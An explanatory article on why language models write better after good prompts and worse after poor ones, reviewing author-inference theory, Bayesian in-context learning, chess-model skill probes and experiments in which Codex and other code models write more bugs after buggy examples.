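# How language models infer a writer's competence from the prompt and match it in their output

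## How predicting text can involve guessing who wrote it

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. They tend to write better when the prompt is good and worse when it is poor, even on tasks they can handle well. Prompt-matched quality is a neutral name for this tendency. One proposed cause, author inference, is that the model estimates what sort of person wrote the text so far, including how skilled or careful that person is, and then predicts what such a person would write next. The model would then follow a poor prompt with poor work because that is the most likely continuation.

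*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The preceding tokens, called the context, include instructions, examples, questions and whatever the model has already written. To produce a paragraph, software repeatedly draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

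*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build this distribution. In pre-training, the model receives the start of a book, news article, program or forum thread, and an optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable, which produces a base model. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to reinforce helpful, accurate replies and discourage others. A base model has learned which text tends to follow which, from training text that includes both working and broken programs, but it has not been trained to favour correct output.

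People can also direct a model through the context alone, for instance by placing solved examples, called demonstrations, before the task. A prompt with several demonstrations is few-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. Picking up a task from demonstrations, with no change to the model's internal numbers, is called in-context learning.

### Why the writer matters to the prediction

Andreas gives the example of a model that has to continue a text asserting that rutabagas are sentient. General knowledge is of little help, since most writing about vegetables contradicts the claim. It helps more to have some idea of what else a person with that belief would believe. Andreas argues that, to predict documents by many different writers, a reliable model "must infer the likely author of a prefix", and supports the argument with a small network trained on an artificial encyclopedia. He makes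 a weaker claim about real models, which is that they sometimes form approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs and goals, and that these affect what the models write.

Inferring the latent author, the unstated writer of a text, is useful because people are consistent. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. They point out that inferring these characteristics can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Competence is plausibly such a trait, though a programmer's care probably varies more from day to day than their values do.

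It would be a mistake to picture the model settling on one person. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, stress that the output covers the ways *any* person could continue the prompt, and liken the model to "a superposition of authors". In symbols:

P(continuation | context) = Σ P(continuation | author, context) × P(author | context)

The sum runs over every possible author. In each term, the first factor is the probability that the author would write this continuation here, and the second is the probability, given the context, that this author is the writer.

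Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula as an integral over the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, which the training data does not label. They also explain why ordinary pre-training leads towards it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real text, which is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the model's distribution and the corpus's. If the corpus is a mixture of writers, a model that matches the corpus matches the mixture. This holds in an idealised limit of representative data and fully converged training, and it applies only to the model's outputs. A network could produce the right probabilities without any single internal quantity that represents the writer.

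### Careful and careless programmers

In a hypothetical body of code, half the writers are careful and leave a bug in 5% of their functions. The other half are careless and leave a bug in 40%. With no evidence about who is writing, the chance of a bug in the next function is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%.

The effect of evidence is easiest to follow in terms of odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The new odds are the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is from one kind of writer than from the other. Careless writers produce a buggy function 40% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time, so each buggy function multiplies the odds of carelessness by 40/5 = 8. Careless writers produce a clean function 60% of the time and careful ones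 95% of the time, so each clean function multiplies those odds by 60/95, or about 0.63.

| Functions in the context | Odds, careless to careful | Chance the writer is careless | Chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 50% | 22.5% |
| One buggy | 8 : 1 | 88.9% | 36.1% |
| Two buggy | 64 : 1 | 98.5% | 39.5% |
| Three buggy | 512 : 1 | 99.8% | 39.9% |
| One clean | 0.63 : 1 | 38.7% | 18.5% |
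| Two clean | 0.40 : 1 | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| Three clean | 0.25 : 1 | 20.1% | 12.0% |

Careful and careless writers both produce clean code most of the time, so clean code does little to tell them apart. Careful writers seldom produce bugs, so a bug is strong evidence of carelessness. Three bugs make carelessness almost certain, while three clean functions still leave a one in five chance that the writer is careless. After a single bug, it takes five clean functions to bring the probability of carelessness below one half.

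A predictor that always gives a probability of 22.5% has an average penalty of 0.77 bits per function (the training penalty above, with base-2 logarithms). A predictor given the writer of each function would have an average penalty of 0.63 bits. Next-token training favours any internal computation that closes part of this gap.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the model is able to do, and the same model might give flawless code a high probability in a different context. The predicted bug rate also never exceeds 40%, the rate of the worst writers in the mixture, whereas a rule that only extended the run of bugs could put the probability of another near 100%. Whether the output contains bugs also depends on how the software selects from these probabilities. After three buggy functions, random sampling produces a bug about 40% of the time, while always choosing the more likely outcome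 produces clean code every time.

The example also assumes that bugs in different functions are independent once the writer is known. Real functions in one file share a project, a template and sometimes the same copied mistake, so a third bug is weaker evidence about the writer than it is in the table.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Updating odds in this way is Bayesian inference. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it to explain why a model trained on ordinary documents can pick up a task from a bare list of examples, which looks quite unlike those documents. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

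In their theory, a hidden concept is chosen at random for each training document. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each. One concept might be the usual order of facts in an encyclopedia biography, from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt consists of *n* independent examples, all from one concept, with a separator between them, followed by a test input. The prediction follows the author formula with "concept" in place of "author", averaging over concepts and weighting each by its probability given the prompt.

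The proof assumes that the language model matches the training distribution exactly and that this distribution covers the prompt's concept. It also assumes that separators are not much more likely under one concept than another, that examples begin roughly as text does after a separator, and that no step in the prompt is impossible under the right concept. The last condition, called distinguishability, is that each example supplies enough evidence against every wrong concept. This evidence is measured as the divergence between the token probabilities in the prompt and those that the wrong concept predicts, summed over the tokens of an example. The sum must exceed an error term that covers the unnatural joins between examples, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

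Under these conditions, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one behaves like exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* settles at a negative number. This relative weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, much as each bug in the table divides the careful writer's relative weight by eight. With unlimited examples, the model's top prediction becomes the best one possible. If concepts are too similar to distinguish, Xie and colleagues prove only that, under further assumptions, the error falls as the examples get longer.

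They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of this kind of synthetic text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when it consisted of random transitions, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. In-context learning therefore depended on the mixture of concepts in the training data, at least at this scale.

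The theory does not model writers or their skill. A concept can be a topic, a format or a task. Every demonstration is assumed to come from the concept that the model is supposed to find, so the theory does not cover mistaken demonstrations unless one adds "text by people who make mistakes" to the list of concepts. Author inference adds that concept to Xie and colleagues' theory. Their theorem also does not establish how quickly a real model that has had some post-training would get to the right answer from a handful of examples.

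### How closely real models follow the rule

Coin flips make a good test because the correct answer is easy to compute. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that base models largely ignored a sentence stating a coin's bias and still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. When shown sample flips, the models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires. When the bias switched halfway through 100 flips, an update that gradually discounts older flips best described the models' behavior. If models discount evidence about writers in the same way, a recent bug in the prompt would affect their estimate of the writer's competence more than an older one.

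Models update in the right direction more reliably than by the right amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven post-trained models and found that small ones often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards certainty. Better inference of a hidden trait, such as a film-goer's taste, did not reliably lead to better predictions of what depended on that trait. Similarly, a model could infer that a writer is careless but make little use of this in its predictions.

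Bigelow and colleagues gave a post-trained Llama model up to 128 question-and-answer pairs whose answers suited a particular character, such as a narcissist. The probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then jumped, then levelled off. This shape makes sense in terms of odds, because when a persona starts out very improbable, multiplying its odds several times barely changes its probability, but a few more multiplications raise it above one half. In the model the researchers fitted to their results, evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples, unlike in the simple table.

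*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) raises the main objection to the Bayesian account. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor cannot change its forecast, on average, by inventing more data. In the code example, the opening forecast is 22.5%. If the predictor first makes up one function, there is a 22.5% chance that the function has a bug, which raises the forecast to 36.1%, and a 77.5% chance that it is clean, which lowers the forecast to 18.5%. The average is still 22.5%. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, with forecasts drifting over longer runs of invented data, and Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That conclusion looks right for exact updating, but author inference only requires predictions to shift in the right direction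 when evidence about the writer appears.

### Explanations that need no author

A model could match the quality of its prompt without estimating anything about the writer. Under the surface continuation hypothesis, the model copies or extends visible patterns, so a buggy line makes similar lines more likely no matter who wrote it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a crude form of this in five models. Any token already in the context, even a random word, became more probable, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100.

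Another view is that the model infers the task rather than the author, and that buggy examples lead it to treat writing code with the same bug as the task. In Reynolds and McDonell's similar reading of few-shot prompts, the examples mainly help the model locate a task it already learned in training.

Text unlike the training text may make a model's computation less accurate without the model inferring anything about the writer. Xie and colleagues found that their networks sometimes did worse with a few examples than with none, and suspected a similar cause, the distracting structure of the prompt.

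Finally, a model can adjust to its reader by simplifying, reassuring or agreeing. In simulated conversations about personal conflicts, Samanta and colleagues found that models offered more reassurance to users who conceded fault and more sympathy to users who defended themselves.

These processes can run side by side in one model. Literal copying cannot explain all in-context learning. In an example from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the right answer after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" is "Cairo", a word that does not appear in the context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Removing heads that encode the task reduced few-shot accuracy far more than removing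 heads that copy, and the gap widened with model size. This suggests that models rely more on task inference than on copying for ordinary few-shot problems, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network also tracks the writer.

### When the prompt and the reply have different authors

The formula fits a document with one author, but in a chat the user writes the prompt and the model writes the reply as a different character. Marks and colleagues explain that the software formats the conversation as a dialogue and has the model complete the turn of an assistant persona that post-training has shaped. Spelling mistakes in a question are then evidence about the user. They are relevant to the reply only to the extent that the two writers' qualities are correlated, as they might be on a web forum where careless questions attract careless answers.

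Post-training may weaken even that link. A base model can write either side of a dialogue, guided by the context, but Kang and colleagues argue that the personality behind a post-trained model's reply is largely independent of the context. Their experiments test this only indirectly, since they measure how well the two kinds of model predict what people say. The independence cannot be complete, because when Bigelow and colleagues placed their in-character answers in the assistant's earlier turns, the post-trained model took up the character. Unlike a badly written question, poor text in the assistant's turns is direct evidence about the writer the model has to continue.

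## An artificial encyclopedia and a chess model

Author inference is hard to check in a large language model because nobody has a list of who wrote its training text or how skilled each writer was. Researchers can instead train a small model on text whose authors they know, without giving the model the authors' identities. They then look for information about the authors in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Andreas did this with an artificial encyclopedia whose authors differ in their beliefs. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did it with chess games whose players differ in skill.

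### Three types of encyclopedia author

The encyclopedia describes a made-up world in statements such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article is unsigned and consists of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small LSTM, an older type of network than the transformers behind current language models, on 10,000 of these articles.

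Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author. The remaining 36% mixed the two sets, so only an O-type author could have written them. These shares are close to the one-third that each type had in the training data. A network that drew each statement from the encyclopedia as a whole, regardless of author type, would have mixed the sets in nearly every article.

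Andreas then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the author type from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. It was right for 98% of new articles. No method could do better if the two sets are equally large, share no statements and use one token per statement. One in 16 O-type articles would then open, by chance, with five statements from the same set and look exactly like A-type or B-type articles, so the highest possible accuracy would be 97.9%.

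A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Andreas averaged the network's activations over A-type articles and started new articles from that average. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the other 11%.

Andreas calls a language model an "agent model" in this sense. An agent here has beliefs, goals and intentions that lead it to act or write. The network models agents because it captures how an author's beliefs relate to the author's text, and it can imitate a given author from the right starting state. Andreas doesn't regard the network itself as an agent, since one of its articles may contradict the next.

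The authors in this experiment differ in belief rather than competence, and their statements reveal those beliefs far more quickly than ordinary prose would. The O-type authors come closest to incompetence because they contradict themselves. The network still reproduced their articles about as often as those articles appeared in training.

### Estimating a chess player's skill

Elo ratings measure chess players' competence, rising when they win and falling when they lose. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models learned to predict the next character in a string of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They received no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules, but the larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

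Karvonen's probe used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to decide whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It classified 90.5% of players correctly with the larger model, and 69.3% with an untrained network of the same size. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the moves, so a classifier can probably extract some crude clues to skill from them. Only the 21-point difference is evidence that training taught the model to estimate skill. Karvonen also found that probes on untrained networks improved in deeper layers, but could not explain why.

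The choice of groups made the task easier because the probe never had to place a typical player; most players in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Fine distinctions in skill are difficult for any method. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes an earlier, purpose-built estimator that needed 26 chess games to predict a player's rank with over 80% accuracy. Karvonen's results suggest that the model contains a rough estimate of skill, good enough to separate weak club players from strong ones.

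### Weak play after random openings

To find out whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen built a skill vector. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This gave a list of 512 numbers for each layer, which he added to the activations as the model played:

new activations = old activations + α × skill vector

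The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards weak play. Changing a model's behaviour this way is a form of steering. Karvonen kept α small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

The opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

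| Model and opening | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, even though random moves by both sides should favour neither on average. In a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that this happened because the model learned to predict moves. Players who open with 20 random moves are probably not very good, so an accurate predictor should expect more weak moves from them. When he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

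On this account, adding the vector raises the model's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicts better moves again. The change restored about half of the performance the larger model had lost because of the random opening. In games from the normal start, there was little performance to restore. The average rating in the training games is 1690, above the model's own playing strength, so the model was already predicting the moves of players at least as good as itself.

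### Skill, good moves or an unfamiliar board

The model may also have played badly because the positions were strange. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer only on Stockfish's preferred moves, so it had no weak players to imitate. It chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on ordinary positions. The researchers had removed positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with from its training data, and on these it chose the top move 30% of the time. However, it solved puzzles with similarly unfamiliar boards almost as well as ordinary puzzles.

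Unfamiliar boards probably explain some, but not all, of the drop in Karvonen's experiment. The skill vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about the current board. If adding it lets the model find good moves, the model must already have computed most of what it needed to find them. The vector restored only half of the lost performance, and Karvonen leaves open whether the model generalises poorly to strange games or a less crude intervention would recover more.

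What the vector represents is less clear. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), an earlier blog post, Karvonen concedes that the probe may detect a feature that is only correlated with skill. Strong players' games contain better moves, fewer lost pieces and different openings, and the vector includes every such average difference. It could therefore represent that the moves so far have been good, or simply favour good moves, without representing a player. The win rates fit any of these readings. A vector that favoured good moves would also help little from the normal starting position if the model were already playing near its limit.

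A better test would vary the evidence about the players while keeping the quality of the moves fixed. Karvonen also doesn't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size. That comparison would show how much of the collapse after subtraction is general damage to the model, since the legality check rules out only the worst damage.

Simple copying is a poor explanation on any of these readings, because after a random opening the model has to produce legal moves for positions it has almost certainly never seen. The experiment is good evidence that the model carries forward some summary of how well people have played and uses it to choose the next move, but weaker evidence that this summary is about a person.

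### Models that receive the player's rating

Other chess models receive the player's rating as an input or estimate it by an explicit procedure. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a system explicitly designed to infer a player's skill. It has seven models, one for each skill group, that predict a move from the few before it. The system adapts its predictions to the skill the player has shown so far, and was up to 39.1% more accurate than the benchmark.

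A player's moves contain information that their rating does not. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a model that correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, more than any earlier system. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings, but its predictions improved substantially when it also received the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) reports a similar gain of 5.24 percentage points from the last 20 moves. Some of this extra information may be about how well the player is doing that day, but some must be about the player's plans, which have nothing to do with competence.

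Supplying the rating also lets researchers study what happens inside a model when it imitates a weak player. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used Maia-2, an earlier model that predicts human moves for 11 rating categories. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the rating is low and finds the best move when it is high. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating. Maia-2 still represented a threat when it predicted a move that ignored it.

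Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%. They also amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so the larger gain depends on which features are amplified.

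These figures come from positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating. Each retrained layer specialised in one concept and lost much of its gain on positions that involved other concepts. The concepts also describe only the current board, not positions several moves ahead. The experiment shows that a model can produce a weak player's move while its activations contain enough information for a better one. It can't show that a model infers skill, because Maia-2 receives the rating directly.

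A high rating can't give a model ability it lacks. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie, a chess model that receives each rating as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" token. A rating of 500 is all weak, 3000 is all strong and 1750 is an even mix. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie came within 49 points of its opponents' strength on average when it searched through possible future moves. Without search, it matched their strength much less closely.

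### Playing better than the training authors

A model that imitates people can perform better than the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

They did so only at low temperature, a setting at which the software almost always takes the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Suppose that many weak players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and that no single blunder accounts for more than 10% of their moves. A model that matches this mixture also finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it almost always finds the best move, because it plays the players' most common choice, as if they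 had voted.

The paper proves that a model that matches the mixture can't beat its best author on average unless the temperature is changed. The proof assumes every author is equally likely in every position. In the experiments, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with most of the benefit in a few positions.

The model trained on players up to 1500 did not outplay them. The researchers suggest that stronger players' moves are less varied, and they found less variety in the positions common enough to measure. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player but keeps errors that most players share. By the same logic, low temperature would not stop a model from making the typical mistakes of the kind of writer its prompt suggests.

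In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that all authors are equally likely to write about any topic. They trained language models on paragraphs about fictional people and places by simulated authors, each of whom was right about only some of the facts. With 100 authors who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, sampling at temperature 0, which acts as a vote among the authors, gave over 80% correct answers. When authors wrote mostly about what they knew, accuracy was nearly perfect given enough authors, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

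Abreu and colleagues call this second route skill selection. For two authors, *a* and *b*, they prove that a model can outperform both through selection only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) × (*g*(*a* | *x*) − *g*(*b* | *x*))] > 0

Here *x* is a question or other context, *r* is how well an author does on it, *g* is the probability that the author wrote it, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, an author who is more likely to have written a context must also tend to be better at continuing it. Lawyers, for example, write most of what people publish about law.

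They also tested questions that required combining two facts, where no single author knew both. Their model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

Skill selection can lower the quality of a model's output as well as raise it. A senseless chess opening is more likely to come from a beginner, who is worse at continuing the game, so a model that weights authors by their probability will predict worse moves. But a model can select for skill without representing authors. If lawyers write most of the sentences about a statute, the correct statement will usually be the most common one, and a model can learn it from frequency alone.

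## Codex and examples that contain bugs

In Karvonen's chess games, random openings suggested weak players, but they also put the model in positions it had rarely seen. These two effects are easier to separate in code, because a file can contain several faulty functions that have no bearing on the next one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used such files to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex came from further training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. It was trained only to predict the next token, not to act as an assistant.

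### Three solved problems and a new one

The experiment uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring describing what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and tests check the result. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems.

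The researchers wrote one subtly wrong solution to each of 30 of the problems, then tested Codex on 158 problems. Some prompts contained only the problem to be solved. Others began with three examples from the pool of 30, with either correct solutions or buggy ones. The problem to be solved never appeared among the examples. In some prompts, the researchers also added a comment asking for correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

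One of the buggy solutions is for a function called `anti_shuffle`, which should sort the characters within each word and leave the words in their places:

```
return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The function should sort the characters in `i`, which is one word, but it sorts those in `s`, the whole sentence. If the input is a single word, the two are the same, so "hello" correctly becomes "ehllo". For "Hello World!!!" the right answer is "Hello !!!Wdlor", but the function sorts all 14 characters together and returns the result twice. Another buggy function should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first planet is farther from the Sun than the second.

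Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and adding a comment asking for correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues present these results in a graph, without exact pass rates. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so part of the gap may exist because the correct examples helped, not because the buggy ones hurt.

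The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example of careful and careless programmers, the probability of a bug is nearly 40% after three buggy functions. If a bug were a single choice with a probability of 40%, it would appear in only about 12% of samples at this temperature, so mild shifts towards bad code would mostly disappear. The remaining gap suggests that the buggy examples changed which continuation the model ranked first on some problems.

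Copying explains little of this, because the mistakes in the examples differ from one another, and a mistake like sorting the wrong variable doesn't carry over to a new problem about palindromes. Codex seems to have picked up something more general, perhaps that the programmer makes mistakes or that the task is to write solutions that are nearly right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since Codex would write more bugs under either one.

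### Able to do better

Chen and colleagues call this behaviour misalignment. Informally, a system is misaligned if it can do what people want but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it can't. Because it is unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions, they also give conditions that experiments can check. A model is misaligned if it produces B where the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

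Capability here includes ability that doesn't show in normal use. A model counts as capable if a better prompt, a small amount of further training or a direct change to its internals would bring the ability out. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. Codex is capable of writing better code by this definition, because it does so after correct examples. To argue that Codex can also tell when the user wants correct code, the researchers point to the comment asking for it and assume that a little further training would teach Codex to detect that comment. The assumption is plausible, but relying on it makes this the weaker half of their case.

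Under this definition, the same output can be aligned for one user and misaligned for another. For example, someone collecting typical programming mistakes for a course might want Codex to continue a list of buggy functions with another buggy one.

The definition also doesn't explain why a model would do worse than it can. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation close to author inference, though they don't mention authors. They argue that, given its training, Codex is better described as trying to continue the prompt by matching or generalising its training data than as trying to help. They therefore expected it to continue confused code with confused code, and insecure code with insecure code, even if it could write better code.

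### Unfamiliar code or ordinary bad code

Three buggy functions in a row may be so unusual that Codex can't write good code after them, just as a chess model can play badly from strange positions. Codex would then be incompetent in that situation rather than misaligned. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They designed the bugs to be of common kinds, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. Code with such bugs often runs without errors but gives a wrong answer.

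The Codex paper's sample prompt doesn't fit this description perfectly. As printed, the solution to a problem about prime numbers ends in `return x if is_prime(x)`, which is not valid Python. A function that can't run is less common in published projects than one that sorts the wrong variable.

Later evidence mostly supports their reply. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex was about equally confident in completions that matched a known bug and completions that matched its correction, so common bugs don't seem to be unusual to the model. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model, for 5,000 working Python programs. Across five open models, badly structured programs were about as surprising as well-structured ones. But Borg and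 colleagues cite earlier research in which buggy code was less predictable than correct code.

A more direct test would put odd but correct functions before the new problem. If unfamiliarity were the cause, these functions should lower the quality of the model's code about as much as buggy ones do.

### A bug in the unfinished function

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the function the model has to finish. They took correct HumanEval solutions and replaced one operator in each with its opposite, such as plus with minus. They then cut each function off at a later line and gave the model the beginning. The table shows pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt, for two families of open code models.

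| Model | Correct beginning | No beginning | Buggy beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

Real mistakes had a similar effect. When Dinh and colleagues prompted models with the beginnings of rejected programming contest entries, pass@1 was 1.2–4.3%, compared with 24.1–37.8% for the beginnings of the same users' accepted entries.

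These drops are far larger than needed to show that output quality matches the prompt, but they provide little evidence about why. In one problem, the function has to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct beginning adds each transaction to the balance, and the buggy one subtracts it. The obvious next step is to check whether the balance is below zero, which now gives the wrong answer for two simple deposits. The function could still be correct if it checked whether the balance is above zero, since every sign is reversed. But a good programmer is unlikely to write that and would instead go back and correct the subtraction, which a model that only adds text to the end can't do.

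A model could therefore fail because it inferred a careless programmer, or because it completed the code as an expert would have if the beginning had been correct. Dinh and colleagues inspected the failures of the larger CodeGen model and found that the most common pattern, present in 90% of the instances with failures, was that the model did not react to the bug and gave its usual completion. This favours the second explanation, because a model has to detect a mistake before it can infer anything from it.

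The researchers' repair results also suggest that much of the code the models added was sound. Running the finished functions through a separate program that corrects small mistakes, such as wrong operators and misused variables, raised the pass rate for functions with buggy beginnings to 22.5–25.2%. If the models had responded to the bug by writing generally careless code, correcting one or two mistakes would probably have fixed fewer functions.

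### Bugs that programmers have made before

A model can also write buggy code when the prompt contains no errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and traces some of these bugs to faulty code in the public repositories that models learn from.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from the histories of Java projects, all of which developers had later corrected by changing existing lines. The researchers gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the faulty and corrected versions. GPT-4 wrote the corrected line in 12.27% of cases, compared with 29.85% when it had to complete ordinary lines with a similar structure, taken from the same files where possible. These figures count only exact matches, so they leave out correct lines that GPT-4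 wrote differently.

Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although their counts for the seven models give about 40% overall. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B, a small open model, to 82.61% for GPT-4o. The researchers take the exact matches as a sign that the models had memorised faulty versions of the code. Such memorisation has little to do with the quality of the prompt, because the code before a faulty line in a mature project may be excellent. The faulty lines may also be harder than ordinary lines, because a programmer had already got each one wrong.

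Jesse and colleagues had seen the same tendency earlier, on a set of 16,899 one-line Java bugs. Codex and similar models reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known correction. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used the same bugs to test how much of this tendency memorisation explains. They searched Stack v2, a public code collection used to train all the models they tested, for the buggy and corrected versions of each line with some surrounding code. They found neither version in 67% of cases. The models still reproduced the bug more often than the correction in those cases, but the tendency was strongest when only the bug was in the collection.

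Memorisation is therefore only part of the explanation. Another part may be that these mistakes are easy to make. For every bug in the set, a programmer made the mistake at that exact point and other programmers failed to notice it at first. A model that predicts what programmers usually write there will often make the same mistake, even if it has never seen that line and has no reason to think the writer is careless.

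Jesse and colleagues found that most models produced fewer known bugs when they added automatically generated comments to the code. For Codex, even comments based on the buggy version lowered the ratio of bugs to corrections. Those comments described the wrong behavior, which suggests that comments don't help only by describing what the code should do. Programmers who comment their code may be more careful on average, and Codex may have learned that association. This would fit author inference, but the comments could also have helped by changing the prompt in some other way.

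### Current models and agents in poor code

Codex, CodeGen and GPT-4 are now old. Current coding agents can read a whole project, run programs and revise their own work, so they don't have to continue from a mistake. Most of the underlying models have also had extensive post-training. Researchers have recently tested several of these systems on poor code, but not with the prompts used in the Codex experiment, which put buggy examples before an unrelated function.

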